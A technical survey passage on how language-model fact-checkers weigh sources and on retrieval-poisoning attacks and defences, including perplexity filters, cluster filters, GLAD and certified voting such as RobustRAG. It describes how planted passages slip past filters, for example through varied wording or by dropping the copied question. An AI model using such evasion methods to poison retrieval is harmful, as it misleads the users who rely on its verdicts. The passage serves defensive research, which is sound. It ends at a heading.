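One way to avoid this circularity is to start with facts established independently of the websites being judged. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google did this in *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), using 2.8 billion statements that software had extracted from the web. When they set websites' starting reliability by checking the sites' statements against Freebase, a large public database of facts, the method got better at separating true statements from false ones. Its score on a standard measure rose from 0.44 to 0.69, where 1 is perfect. Freebase also supplied many of the test labels, so this probably overstates the improvement.

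The system also had to account for its own reading errors, which were far more common than errors on the websites themselves. A method that doesn't account for misreadings will attribute them to accurate sites. The same risk exists when a language model summarises pages for a verifier.

The accuracy scores had almost no relation to PageRank, Google's measure of how prominently other pages link to a site. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15 percent for PageRank, and all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. The researchers inspected 100 sites with high accuracy scores and judged 85 of them trustworthy, but only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5. Some of the other 15 scored well by stating trivial facts, such as a site about Hindi films that mostly states that the films are in Hindi. An attacker could get a good score the same way. The system didn't detect copying, because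 existing techniques could not handle billions of sources.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) applies these ideas to language models. The system gets an answer from each source separately, then takes a vote weighted by each source's estimated reliability. If it can't tell which sources are more reliable, the result is an ordinary majority vote, which a coordinated group can win.

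### What language models respond to instead

Most verifiers do none of this explicitly and leave the weighing to the language model. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) tested what decides which side a model takes, using real web pages on disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. The model was given one passage for each side. A passage's win rate is how often the model sided with it against opposing passages, with each pair shown in both orders.

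Editing a passage to make it more obviously about the question raised its win rate substantially, although the edits added no evidence. Adding scientific references or a more confident tone, which can affect how credible people find a text, had little effect or lowered the win rate. The models were GPT-4, Claude Instant and three open models from 2023. They were given only the text, without the page's address or date.

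Relevance deserves some weight, because a document that doesn't address the claim has a likelihood ratio of 1. But if two documents both address it, the one that repeats the question more closely is no more likely to be true. Retrievers already favour such documents, so a model with the same preference counts relevance twice. Wan and colleagues also asked LLaMA-2 Chat to rate how convincing single passages were, and the ratings had little relation to which passages prevailed over conflicting ones. A verifier's explanation of why it trusted a source may therefore be unreliable.

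Later tests added labels naming the source. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 open models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families two tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, product or place. The sources were also invented, so no model could know their track record. Overall, the models trusted government agencies most, then newspapers, then individuals and social-media users. They also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

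The same researchers then set a government source against social media and varied how the social-media answer appeared. The change in preference is the average over the 13 models, in percentage points of probability.

| Social-media answer | Change in preference | Does it add an independent source? |
|---|---|---|
| Two tables from two users | 34 | Possibly |
| One table credited to two users | 6 | Possibly |
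| The same table twice from one user | 30 | No |

Every model switched to the social-media answer when the table appeared twice, even with one user's name on both copies. When the table appeared once and was attributed to the same two users, the models still preferred the government's answer. Their answers depended mostly on how often the text appeared, rather than on how many people had posted it. Instructions to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original preference. Further training of the smallest Gemma model, combined with a similar instruction, cut the effect of repetition by up to 79 percent, but the researchers tested this only on the same kind of table.

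*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), which compares models' answers with exact Bayesian results, reports that an instruction about repeated sources can also make a model give too little weight to evidence that isn't a copy. It cites an earlier measurement that put this loss at 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds. The loss is small compared with the 0.85 that a source with 70 percent accuracy should contribute, but it applies to every honest document.

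AI agents can give more weight to a source's name than to the substance of what it offers. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, had 12 agents search for products, hotels and papers. When the better item came from a site the model disfavoured, agents chose an item from a favoured site that met one requirement fewer about two-thirds of the time. When the sites were reversed, they almost never chose the worse item. Relabelling an item with a favoured site's name made agents choose it more often, so a site impersonating a favoured one would also benefit. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that such preferences are strong in large models and similar across models. Asking several models would therefore do little to cancel them out.

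A model's stated certainty may not reflect the quality of its source either. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), GPT-4o answered more accurately when given more credible evidence, but the probabilities it assigned to its answers did not rise accordingly.

The order of the documents affects models' answers, though it should make no difference. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) gave six models one correct and one incorrect document on medical questions. All six did better when the correct document came first, by 2 to 19 percentage points, and swapping the two documents changed 18.6 percent of the answers on average. Shuffling the documents doesn't remove the problem, because one of them still has to come first. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) found that after random shuffling, the first of six passages still accounted for about 47 percent of the influence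 on answers to questions with several viewpoints, for both Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B, compared with the 17 percent expected if all six passages had equal influence.

### Corroboration and source criticism

Schlichtkrull argues that AI agents should look for other evidence and find out who is speaking, as careful readers do. The second habit is source criticism, which historians use to decide which documents to rely on and how to read them. In the proposed procedure, an agent picks out the claims worth checking, searches for further evidence, examines the sources, decides what to believe, and explains the decision to the user.

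Schlichtkrull wrote 60 scenarios with Claude Opus 4's help, each containing a misleading document about charities, finance, health, law, politics or worthless products. As the first section described, 19 models decided whether to pass each document on to a user. In further runs, the models also saw a sentence refuting the document, a critical note about its source, or both. The table shows how often they still passed the document on, with averages calculated from the published results.

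| Model | No help | Refutation | Warning about the source | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 45% | 25% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 43% | 12% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 65% | 33% | 7% | 3% |
| Command R+ | 98% | 77% | 38% | 32% |
| Average of all 19 | 88% | 39% | 15% | 5% |

The warning worked better than the refutation, and the two together worked best. Larger models were not consistently better at using either. Without help, the models missed false charity appeals almost every time. Schlichtkrull notes that these appeals are hard to check because donors want to act soon after a disaster, before good evidence exists.

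The result shows that models can use accurate warnings, but not that they can produce them, because Schlichtkrull supplied both the refutations and the warnings. Every document in the test was misleading, so a model that rejected anything with a warning attached would have scored perfectly. That model would also have rejected an honest page that someone had smeared. Schlichtkrull acknowledges that fact-checking systems of the time judged only 60 to 65 percent of real claims correctly, and that attackers can poison the evidence used for the check. Earlier work he cites found that a second search can gather background on a source automatically. This would make the warning less dependent on a person, but it would still depend on the web.

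Corroboration also helps only if the second source is independent. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) points out that the newsroom two-source rule counts independent sources, not publications, so a hundred newspapers that print the same agency report count as one source. The paper studies how duplicated news misleads language models used as judges, and its signal is the independence of reports rather than the reputation of outlets. Wang and colleagues report that, when building the GPE benchmark, they told their search agent to avoid retellings from the same origin and linked documents to publishers in a graph so that others can trace reused evidence.

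### The case against credibility ratings

A simpler way to take sources into account is to rate outlets in advance and give higher-rated ones more weight. Critics object that this entrenches established outlets. New and small publications start with low ratings, so verifiers discount their accurate reports and give more weight to a famous outlet's mistakes.

There is good evidence for the first complaint. Most of the trustworthy sites that the Google researchers inspected had low PageRank. Schlichtkrull cites a study in which journalists rated claims from men as more credible than claims from women, and warns that verifiers could learn such habits and shut out marginalised speakers. Schuster, Gautam and Markert regard trust in institutions as generally sound, but note that lobbyists can capture them and that individuals sometimes know better. In a 1951 study, American readers found the physicist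 Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

The second complaint is that ratings fail when a trusted source makes a mistake. A news agency's error may reach dozens of highly rated outlets, which then all appear to confirm it. Among the bookshops, the ones that others copied most often were error-prone, so their errors could spread widely. Ratings can also help an attacker who alters a page on a respected site or imitates the site's name. The edited documents in GPE, for example, kept the apparent source of the originals.

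Defenders can reply that a rating need not reward fame. Knowledge-Based Trust scored sites on accuracy, which raised the scores of obscure sites and lowered those of popular gossip sites. A rating can also be specific to a subject, so that a local paper scores well on its own town council. Under the log-odds rule with even prior odds, four independent sources that are each right 70 percent of the time can overrule one that is right 95 percent of the time. The verifier can limit the damage from a copied error by counting the copies as one source.

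These replies answer the objection to fixed lists of good and bad outlets better than they solve the problem of newcomers. A site without a record needs a starting weight, and a generous one helps attackers as much as honest newcomers. A sensible compromise is to give an unknown source little weight by itself but let it prompt a search for records, data or witnesses that would settle the matter. If no such evidence exists and one trusted source is wrong, no system of weights will reveal the error. A source that is right 95 percent of the time will mislead a verifier on one claim in 20, so the verifier also needs a way to correct verdicts after publication.

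### When to abstain

A verifier should return "supported" or "refuted" only when the evidence makes that verdict likely enough to justify the risk of error. Suppose that a wrong verdict does *L* times as much harm as answering "not enough information". If *p* is the probability of the more likely verdict, giving it is worth the risk when

$$(1-p)L<1,\quad\text{or}\quad p>1-\frac{1}{L}$$

If a wrong verdict is five times as harmful as abstaining, the threshold is 80 percent, and if it is ten times as harmful, 90 percent. In the example where five sources copied one origin, the claim was 89 percent likely to be true, which meets the lower threshold but falls just short of the higher one. The result also depends on the prior, which is how likely the claim was before the search. If the prior had been only 10 percent, the same evidence would leave the claim slightly less than 50 percent likely,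 and the verifier should abstain under either threshold.

Often the verifier won't know whether the sources are independent, and it shouldn't assume that they are. If full independence and full copying seem equally likely beforehand, the claim in the example is 87 percent likely to be true. This is close to the figure for copying, because copying better explains why all five agree. If the verifier can't estimate the chance of copying even roughly, it should work out the verdict under each assumption and abstain if the two verdicts differ. It should also abstain if reversing the order of the documents changes the verdict, since that shows the verdict doesn't rest on the evidence.

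Contradiction alone does not justify abstaining or calling a claim disputed. A page that would exist whether or not the claim were true has no weight, and a weak page has little, so neither should pull a well-supported claim below the threshold. In GPE, Wang and colleagues use a single label, "uncertain", for evidence that is either insufficient or highly conflicting. A reader would learn more from a justification that specifies which applies and what evidence could settle the claim.

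Models seldom abstain without a rule that tells them when to. Schuster, Gautam and Markert repeated their test with "can't be answered" as a third option. The models saw two equally plausible tables about an invented subject, with no sources given. The log-odds were therefore exactly 0, and "can't be answered" was always the right choice. Seven of the 13 models gave that option a probability below 3 percent, and only one gave it more than 50 percent.

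## Filtering suspect passages

A system can remove suspect documents from the retriever's results before the verifier has to weigh them. The filter needs some sign that separates planted passages from genuine ones. Most filters look for this sign only in the text and ignore the publisher and date. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, also lists filters that look for passages with an unusually large influence on the answer.

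### Odd wording

The simplest sign is unnatural language. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a passage of *n* tokens it is

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

where *P* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability is 1/20 for every token, the perplexity is 20. Ordinary prose scores low and a string of unrelated words scores high. A perplexity filter removes every passage above a threshold, which the operator sets so that nearly all known genuine passages get through.

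Filtering out high-perplexity passages works against meaningless strings tuned to a retriever, like those of Zhong and colleagues. It works badly against passages written by a language model, because language models assign high probability to such text. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *TrustRAG* that the perplexities of genuine and planted passages overlapped considerably.

Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, tested a perplexity filter on the passages that Zou and colleagues released with PoisonedRAG. When they set the threshold to let 99 percent of genuine passages through, the filter missed every planted one. A randomly chosen planted passage had higher perplexity than a randomly chosen genuine one about three times in four, but a threshold low enough to catch the planted passages would also have removed many genuine ones.

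### Passages that are too much alike

Other filters compare the retrieved passages with each other. An attacker who uses one model to write several passages about the same claim tends to get similar texts, while genuine pages on a subject vary more. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) reports an average cosine similarity on MS MARCO of 0.976 among planted passages and 0.309 among genuine ones.

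Zhou and colleagues' TrustRAG sorts the embeddings of the retrieved passages into two clusters. It removes a cluster only if its embeddings are unusually close together and its passages share much of their wording. The wording check protects genuine passages that have been grouped with a single planted one. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) also treats tight clusters as suspicious.

RAGDefender, the filter by Kim and colleagues, uses word frequencies to estimate how many passages are fake. It splits the passages into two clusters and picks the five most prominent words in the whole set. If more than half of the passages contain most of these words, it assumes the larger cluster is fake, and otherwise the smaller one. It then removes as many passages as that cluster contains, choosing those that appear most often in the most similar pairs.

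Both methods look for groups of passages, so they have little to detect when only one is planted. TrustRAG's clustering stage had an F1 score between 67 and 100 out of 100 when Zhou and colleagues planted two to five passages per question, but between 2 and 10 when they planted one. Zhou and colleagues accept this weakness because TrustRAG has a second stage, in which the language model compares the remaining passages with an answer from its own memory.

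That second stage provides nearly all the protection against a single planted passage. In a test with GPT-4o on Natural Questions, clustering alone lowered the attack success rate from 39 to 35 percent, and the two stages together lowered it to 4 percent. GPT-4o's memory was a good check here because the model could answer 76 percent of these questions without any documents, but it would be a poor check for news or obscure facts.

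Kim and colleagues report that RAGDefender detected 94 percent of planted passages, its best-known result, but 20 of the 25 passages in that test were planted. The filter estimated on average that 21.4 were planted, and removing that many at random would have caught about 86 percent of the planted ones.

### Why fluent falsehoods lack these signs

A false passage has to be on topic and believable, but it can be well written and unlike other false passages. When Kim and colleagues tested attackers who reworded their passages or made them less alike, RAGDefender still held the attack success rate to 15 percent or less. In later work, however, *Divide and Doubt* (2026) reports that varied planted passages succeed more often than similar ones against cluster filters, and *GuardRAG* (2026), which proposes a newer cluster filter, acknowledges that dispersed passages are harder to isolate.

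Some filters have scored well because of how researchers built the test. Every passage that the PoisonedRAG code inserts contains the target question word for word, which genuine documents seldom do. Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published evaluations of defences and confirmed that at least eight used passages of this kind. They then deleted the question from the passages and changed nothing else. The retriever still returned 93 percent of them for their target questions, but the share missed by a filter called RAGuard (unrelated to the Reddit benchmark of the same name) rose from 19 percent to 76 percent.

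ADMIT's passages are a harder test because they are fluent and written to take account of the genuine evidence. Wu and colleagues ran FakeWatch, a fake-news classifier trained partly on election news, on 2,000 of these planted passages and 2,000 genuine ones. It flagged 53 of the planted passages and two of the genuine ones, so its warnings were nearly always right, but it missed 97 percent of the planted passages.

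Of 15 general-purpose anomaly detectors tested on 100 planted and 100 genuine passages from FEVER, the best classified 68 percent correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Shared wording, which TrustRAG uses as its safeguard, didn't cleanly separate planted from genuine passages either. A method similar to TrustRAG's second stage made ADMIT less successful against GPT-4o but did not stop it.

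An invented regulation can have the same wording as a real one. It is false because no authority issued it, which a detector cannot determine from the text alone.

### How GLAD works

In *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, Qazi, McCrae and Nasir propose GLAD, a filter for fluent false evidence. A planted sentence must resemble the claim closely enough for the retriever to return it, but it contradicts the genuine evidence. Qazi and colleagues therefore expected planted sentences to stand apart from the other results, which is nearly the opposite of the tight group that RAGDefender looks for.

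1. The retriever fetches the 20 sentences most similar to the claim.
2. For each sentence, GLAD averages the cosine similarity between its embedding and those of the other 19. This is the coherence score. Subtracting it from 1 gives the first suspicion score, $S_{\text{geo}}$.
3. GLAD then represents each sentence by its words and two-word phrases, with more weight on the rarer ones, and sorts the 20 sentences into three clusters. It treats the largest cluster as the genuine topic. The lexical isolation score is $S_{\text{lex}}=0.6\,d+0.4\,(1-m/20)$, where *d* is the sentence's distance from the centre of the largest cluster and *m* is the size of the sentence's own cluster.
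4. It rescales each score so that the lowest value among the 20 sentences becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and averages the two.
5. It passes the ten least suspicious sentences to the verifier and drops the other ten.

Suppose a sentence is in a cluster of three and lies 0.7 from the centre of the main cluster. Its lexical isolation score is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.76. A sentence in a main cluster of 14 that lies 0.2 from the centre scores 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.24.

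Calculating these scores takes little computing power, because the retriever has already produced the embeddings and the rest is word counting. The fifth step always removes half of the sentences, even if none are fake.

### False evidence in the training data

To test GLAD, Qazi and colleagues had the open model Gemma 3 12B write five false sentences for every training claim in two benchmarks, RAWFC and LIAR-RAW. RAWFC has three labels and about 248,000 genuine evidence sentences, and LIAR-RAW has six labels and about 627,000. The false sentences made up 3.1 percent of the training evidence in RAWFC and 7.4 percent in LIAR-RAW, where they made up as much as 35 percent of the top ten results.

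The verifier was DeBERTa, a small language model that the researchers trained on the claims and their retrieved evidence. Averaged over five runs, its F1 score on LIAR-RAW fell from about 0.27 to 0.14. On RAWFC it fell only from about 0.57 to 0.53.

An important limit of the experiment is that the researchers added false sentences only to the evidence used to train the verifier, then tested it with evidence from a clean corpus. The drop in accuracy therefore comes from what the verifier learned. The training data might have paired a false claim with invented confirmation and the label "false", teaching the verifier to discount confirmation or ignore evidence altogether.

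This result matters to anyone who trains a verifier on text from the web. It doesn't show that GLAD protects a verifier that is given a false passage while checking a claim, as happens in ADMIT and Fact2Fiction. It also doesn't cover general-purpose language models, which many checkers use without training them on such evidence.

### Detection and recovery

Qazi and colleagues compared GLAD with the two earlier filters and with each of its own scores used alone. They report two measures. Detection is the share of planted sentences that a filter removes. Recovery is the share of the lost performance that it restores:

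$$\text{Recovery}=\frac{F1_{\text{defended}}-F1_{\text{contaminated}}}{F1_{\text{clean}}-F1_{\text{contaminated}}}$$

In one test on LIAR-RAW, contaminated evidence cut the verifier's F1 score from 0.266 to 0.133, and filtering with GLAD raised it to 0.239, recovering about 80 percent of the loss. The table gives the range of detection rates across four tests (two retrievers on each of two benchmarks) and the recovery with each retriever.

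| Filter | Detection | Recovery on RAWFC | Recovery on LIAR-RAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG | 54–72% | 71% and 73% | 47% and 70% |
| RAGDefender | 27–38% | −34% and 0% | 8% and 3% |
| Coherence score alone | 57–78% | 80% and 43% | 45% and 54% |
| Lexical isolation score alone | 17–27% | −8% and −116% | 14% and 4% |
| GLAD | 70–86% | 139% and 72% | 73% and 80% |

GLAD detected the most planted sentences in every test. RAGDefender detected between 27 and 38 percent of them, down from the 94 percent that Kim and colleagues had reported. The comparison cut each set of 20 sentences to ten, so removing sentences at random would have caught about half of the planted ones. RAGDefender did worse than random removal, probably because it removes the sentences that are most alike, and in this data those were often genuine.

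The lexical isolation score also did worse than chance by itself, yet adding it to the coherence score raised detection in all four tests. A score that is usually wrong can still help if it is right when the other score is inconclusive. Qazi and colleagues call the result unexpected, and their tests don't establish the cause.

A filter's detection rate doesn't account for the genuine evidence it removes, so a high rate doesn't guarantee that the verifier's performance will recover. A filter that deleted everything would detect 100 percent of planted sentences but leave the verifier no evidence. With one of the retrievers on RAWFC, the coherence score alone detected 78 percent of planted sentences but recovered only 43 percent of the lost performance, while TrustRAG detected 72 percent and recovered 73 percent. The coherence score may have removed more of the useful evidence, or the planted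 sentences it missed may have been the more harmful ones.

The RAWFC recovery figures are unreliable. Contamination lowered the F1 score by only about 0.04, and scores varied by up to 0.08 between runs of the same set-up, so small chance differences produce values like 139 and −116 percent. The LIAR-RAW figures are more reliable because contamination halved the F1 score.

Filtering a clean corpus with GLAD changed the F1 score by at most 0.012, so Qazi and colleagues suggest leaving it on permanently. Such a small change is reassuring for a filter that discards half of its input, but a verifier with an F1 score of 0.27 already makes so many mistakes that losing an occasional decisive sentence might not noticeably change its score. The researchers also note that their attacker didn't know about GLAD, and that an attacker who did could match the wording of the genuine evidence.

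### When the outlier is true

A filter that removes outliers depends on most of the passages being genuine. GLAD's experiment mostly met this condition, since only five false sentences were written for each claim and the results had 20 places.

Suppose instead that a retriever returns five passages about the urban share of Nigeria's population. Four are planted and give 35 percent, while the genuine one gives 52 percent. The planted passages have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with each other and 0.6 with the genuine one.

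| Passage | Coherence score | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four planted passages | (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.6) / 4 = 0.825 | 0.175 |
| The genuine passage | (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 4 = 0.6 | 0.4 |

The genuine passage gets the highest suspicion score, so a filter that uses this score removes it first. That leaves the verifier with four passages that agree and no evidence of a conflict. Without the filter, the conflict would have been a reason to look further or abstain.

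The same calculation can remove a correct passage even when nobody has planted anything. Suppose four older guidelines give outdated advice on beta-blockers and one new guideline gives the current advice. If the older texts resemble each other as closely as the planted passages did, the filter deletes the new one. New findings and corrections of widespread errors are often outliers like this at first, because they disagree with most existing pages.

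A filter that removes tight groups makes the opposite mistake. It might correctly delete the four planted passages about Nigeria, but it might also delete four honest newspaper reports based on the same press release and keep the one fake that contradicts them. GLAD and RAGDefender can therefore remove opposite passages from the same set, and we can't tell from the similarities alone which filter is right.

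Filters that look for contradictions have the same problem. *InceptionRAG* (2026) describes one that keeps the largest group of passages in which no two contradict each other. In the Nigerian example, that group is the four planted passages.

### The cost when nobody is attacking

Most claims a fact-checker handles are probably not under attack, so it matters a lot how many genuine passages a filter removes. Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 evaluations and found that 12 don't report this number for the threshold the filter actually uses. They measured it themselves on four document collections.

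| Filter | Genuine documents wrongly removed |
|---|---|
| Perplexity threshold | 0.3% |
| RAGDefender | 6% |
| TrustRAG, clustering stage | 24% |
| Contradiction filter | 42% |

Suppose a checker reads ten passages for each of 100 claims, and an attacker has planted five passages for one claim. If the same rates held, TrustRAG's clustering stage would remove about 240 genuine passages and at most five planted ones. RAGDefender would remove about 57 genuine passages. The perplexity filter would remove only about three, but it missed every PoisonedRAG passage. At these rates, a flag is a better reason to search again than to delete the passage.

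Using a strong language model instead of a formula to judge passages can remove many genuine ones. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, in systems that forecast share prices and other events from news. When asked whether a passage was fabricated, the models flagged the fabricated news but also nearly half of the genuine news. News is hard to check from memory, as the ClashEval results on recent events showed.

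Zhang and Stadie also tested a filter in which a model removes the articles it considers fabricated. It stopped an attack that used one invented article. Combined with a second defence that makes separate forecasts from different parts of the archive, it discarded 39 percent of the genuine news and changed 29 percent of the forecasting decisions when there was no attack. The filter alone let through a genuine article in which the attacker had changed a single figure, the kind of edit that did the most damage in the GPE experiment.

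## Verdict rules that tolerate some false documents

Filters have to identify the false passages. Another approach lets some of them through but limits how much each one can affect the verdict. An ordinary verifier reads all its passages together, so one planted passage can change how the model interprets the rest, as the passage about Amsterdam did in ADMIT. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built RobustRAG, in which the model answers from each passage separately and a fixed rule then combines the answers. They call this strategy isolate-then-aggregate. A planted passage can contain anything, including hidden instructions, but it affects only the answer drawn from it.

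In a MADAM-RAG debate, the copies of the model can revise their answers after reading a joint answer, so a false answer can spread. In RobustRAG, no copy sees the others' answers.

### What a certificate proves

Testing a defence against known attacks shows only that those attacks fail, and somebody may later find a better one. A certificate is a proof that the answer stays the same, or that its quality stays above some bound, for up to a stated number of false passages, whatever they contain. Let $E_k$ be the genuine top-k passages and $\mathcal{A}(E_k,m)$ every set of passages that an attacker could produce by planting *m* of them. The verifier *V* has a certificate for claim *c* if

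$$M\big(V(c,E'),y^{*}\big)\ge\tau\quad\text{for every }E'\in\mathcal{A}(E_k,m)$$

Here *M* scores the answer against the reference answer $y^{*}$. If a right verdict scores 1 and a wrong one 0, then τ = 1 means that no *m* planted passages can make the verdict wrong. Xiang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the query, the model and the defence, and can put the planted passages at any rank. Nobody can test the infinitely many passages an attacker could write, so the proof relies on the combining rule, which limits the effect any of them can have.

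### Counting the votes

A verdict has only a few possible labels, so the combining rule can be a simple vote. Suppose a verifier reads the top ten passages and treats "not enough information" as an abstention. If all ten are genuine and count as votes for "true", the score is 10 to 0. Each planted passage replaces the lowest-ranked genuine one, which removes a vote for "true" and adds a vote for "false". Four planted passages leave the score at 6 to 4, and five produce a tie.

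Now suppose six of the genuine passages count as votes for true and four count as abstentions because they don't address the claim. The number of planted passages the vote can tolerate then depends on which genuine passages rank lowest.

| Planted passages | All ten vote true | Six true, four abstain; abstainers rank last | Six true, four abstain; true votes rank last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10–0 | 6–0 | 6–0 |
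| 1 | 9–1 | 6–1 | 5–1 |
| 2 | 8–2 | 6–2 | 4–2 |
| 3 | 7–3 | 6–3 | 3–3 |
| 4 | 6–4 | 6–4 | 2–4 |
| 5 | 5–5 | 5–5 | 1–5 |

In the last column, three planted passages displace three true votes, which is enough to produce a tie. An attacker who can alter existing pages chooses which votes to remove, so the last column applies to that attacker regardless of the ranking.

The general condition uses the votes of the *k* − *m* genuine passages that remain. If $n_T$ of them vote true and $n_F$ vote false, the verdict "true" is certain when

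$$n_T-n_F>m$$

Researchers can check this because they know which passages are genuine. A checker working on a live claim lacks this information, but it can do a similar calculation with the votes it has. Each planted passage may have replaced one that would have voted the other way, which changes the lead by at most two. A lead of more than 2*m* therefore guarantees that *m* planted passages did not change the verdict. For example, a score of 7 to 1 with two abstentions is safe against two planted passages but not three.

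The guarantee is that planting didn't change the verdict. If the genuine passages are wrong, the verdict will be wrong too.

### RobustRAG's results

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG with ten Google results per question. Their 100-question multiple-choice test is the closest to fact-checking because it uses a plain vote. Without an attack, Mistral 7B answered 81 percent correctly and Llama 2 7B answered 78 percent correctly. With one planted passage among the ten, certified accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly whatever that passage contains, was 71 percent for Mistral and 69 percent for Llama.

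Certified accuracy was only 26 to 38 percent for short written answers, which are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "Everest" and "Mount Everest". One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and has the model write a final answer using only those. With ten usable answers, a keyword had to appear in at least two, so a name found only in one planted passage was never used. The other version adds up the probabilities that the separate runs give to each possible next token, so a planted passage can add at most 1 to any token's total.

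RobustRAG did better against actual attacks than these worst-case figures suggest. On the short-answer questions, attacks using one planted passage succeeded 37 to 97 percent of the time against ordinary retrieval and 3 to 15 percent of the time against RobustRAG. But the certified accuracy was zero when half of the passages were planted.

These tests covered question answering with small models from 2023. Researchers could use the GPE benchmark to measure how well voting protects verdicts on claims, since Wang and colleagues designed it to accept any verification method, including one that plans its own searches.

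### Keeping planted documents away from the model

Several later methods have guarantees about the documents the model reads, rather than about its answer. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also starts with a separate answer from each document. A second model then marks which answers contradict each other, and the system keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked documents. The language model reads the chosen documents together and writes the final answer.

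Shen and colleagues prove that this set is very likely to contain no planted documents if the retriever returns enough documents, at most a fifth of them are planted, and the contradiction detector makes few mistakes. With a perfect detector, the method would tolerate any share of planted documents below half. With an imperfect one, if eight of ten documents are genuine, the proof requires the detector to wrongly report a contradiction for fewer than one in 16 pairs of genuine documents. The detector they used labels about 91 percent of ordinary test pairs correctly and 70 percent of deliberately difficult ones. Both figures also cover labels other than contradiction, so they don't show whether the detector meets this requirement.

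Breaking ties by rank makes sense if a high rank is hard to fake. That is more plausible for a large web search engine, whose operators have fought manipulation for decades, than for a retriever that ranks by similarity alone and often puts planted passages first.

The two methods in *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) act earlier, while the retriever is ranking documents. Both look for text that someone added to a document to make the retriever rank it higher. RAGMask hides short stretches of a document one at a time. If hiding a stretch sharply lowers the document's similarity to the query, the system deletes that stretch and ranks the document again.

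RAGPart splits each document into fragments, averages the embeddings of every combination of a certain size, and runs a search with each set of averages. It keeps the documents that appear in the results most often. Suppose a document has five fragments, two of which contain added bait, and the system uses combinations of three. Of the ten combinations, one contains no bait, six contain one baited fragment and three contain both. If averaging dilutes a single baited fragment enough to make it harmless, only three combinations are affected. That is less than half, so RAGPart is guaranteed to keep one such document out of the results. If one baited fragment were enough to get the document retrieved, nine combinations would be affected and the guarantee would fail.

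The guarantee therefore depends on dilution, and it covers only documents that need bait to rank well. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that neither method can stop a plain falsehood on the right subject, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". In their tests, the attacker added bait to randomly chosen irrelevant documents, but in fact-checking, a false passage about the claim is already relevant without bait.

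*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate model, called a surrogate encoder, to look for passages that differ from the majority. The system runs the encoder on the question with each passage in turn and records how the passage changes the encoder's internal state. It then subtracts what these changes have in common, finds the centre of what remains, and keeps the passages closest to that centre, up to half of the total.

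The proof that none of these passages is planted requires that planted passages be in the minority, that the genuine ones lie close together in the encoder's internal space, and that every planted passage lie far enough from every genuine one. Quan and colleagues note that some false documents may not meet the third condition. A checker also can't confirm that condition for a live claim without already knowing which passages are planted.

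The requirements get stricter as the number of planted passages rises. One term in the proof multiplies the spread of the genuine passages by

$$\frac{k}{k-2m}$$

With ten passages, this factor is 1.25 if one is planted and 5 if four are, so the genuine passages have to be much closer together when four are planted. In tests with Mistral 7B, attack success stayed below 14 percent with up to two planted passages. With four or more, the model gave the attacker's answer more often than the correct one, even though four of ten is a minority.

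### A bound on an embedding

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combines the passages as embeddings. In the main tests, it formed all 56 possible groups of three from eight passages. For each group, it found the shortest distance within which more than half of all the groups lay. It chose the group for which this distance was smallest, and gave the model a weighted average of that group's embeddings.

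This requires more than half of the groups to be free of planted passages. With one planted passage, 35 of the 56 groups are clean, but with two, only 20 are. The method's guarantee therefore covers one planted passage out of eight, a much stricter limit than requiring most passages to be clean. Retrieving 12 passages would raise the limit to two, since 120 of the 220 groups would be clean.

Tan and colleagues certify a limit on how far the planted passages can turn the averaged embedding. Under attack, the average bound ranged from 0.84 to 2.34 radians, or about 48 to 134 degrees, depending on the model, dataset and attack. In Yadav's test of stored facts, statements and their contradictions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, or an angle of about 36 degrees. The comparison is rough because the embedding models differ, but if a statement and its contradiction can be 36 degrees apart,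 a bound of 48 degrees doesn't rule out a reversed verdict.

PRA-RAG did better in tests than its certificate guarantees. Attacks succeeded 0 to 9 percent of the time on six models, including GPT-5 mini. But a system can resist attacks and still answer incorrectly. With Mistral 7B on HotpotQA, 3 percent of attacks on PRA-RAG succeeded, but it answered only 37 percent of questions correctly. RobustRAG answered 56 percent correctly, even though 24 percent of attacks on it succeeded.

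### A bound on a search policy

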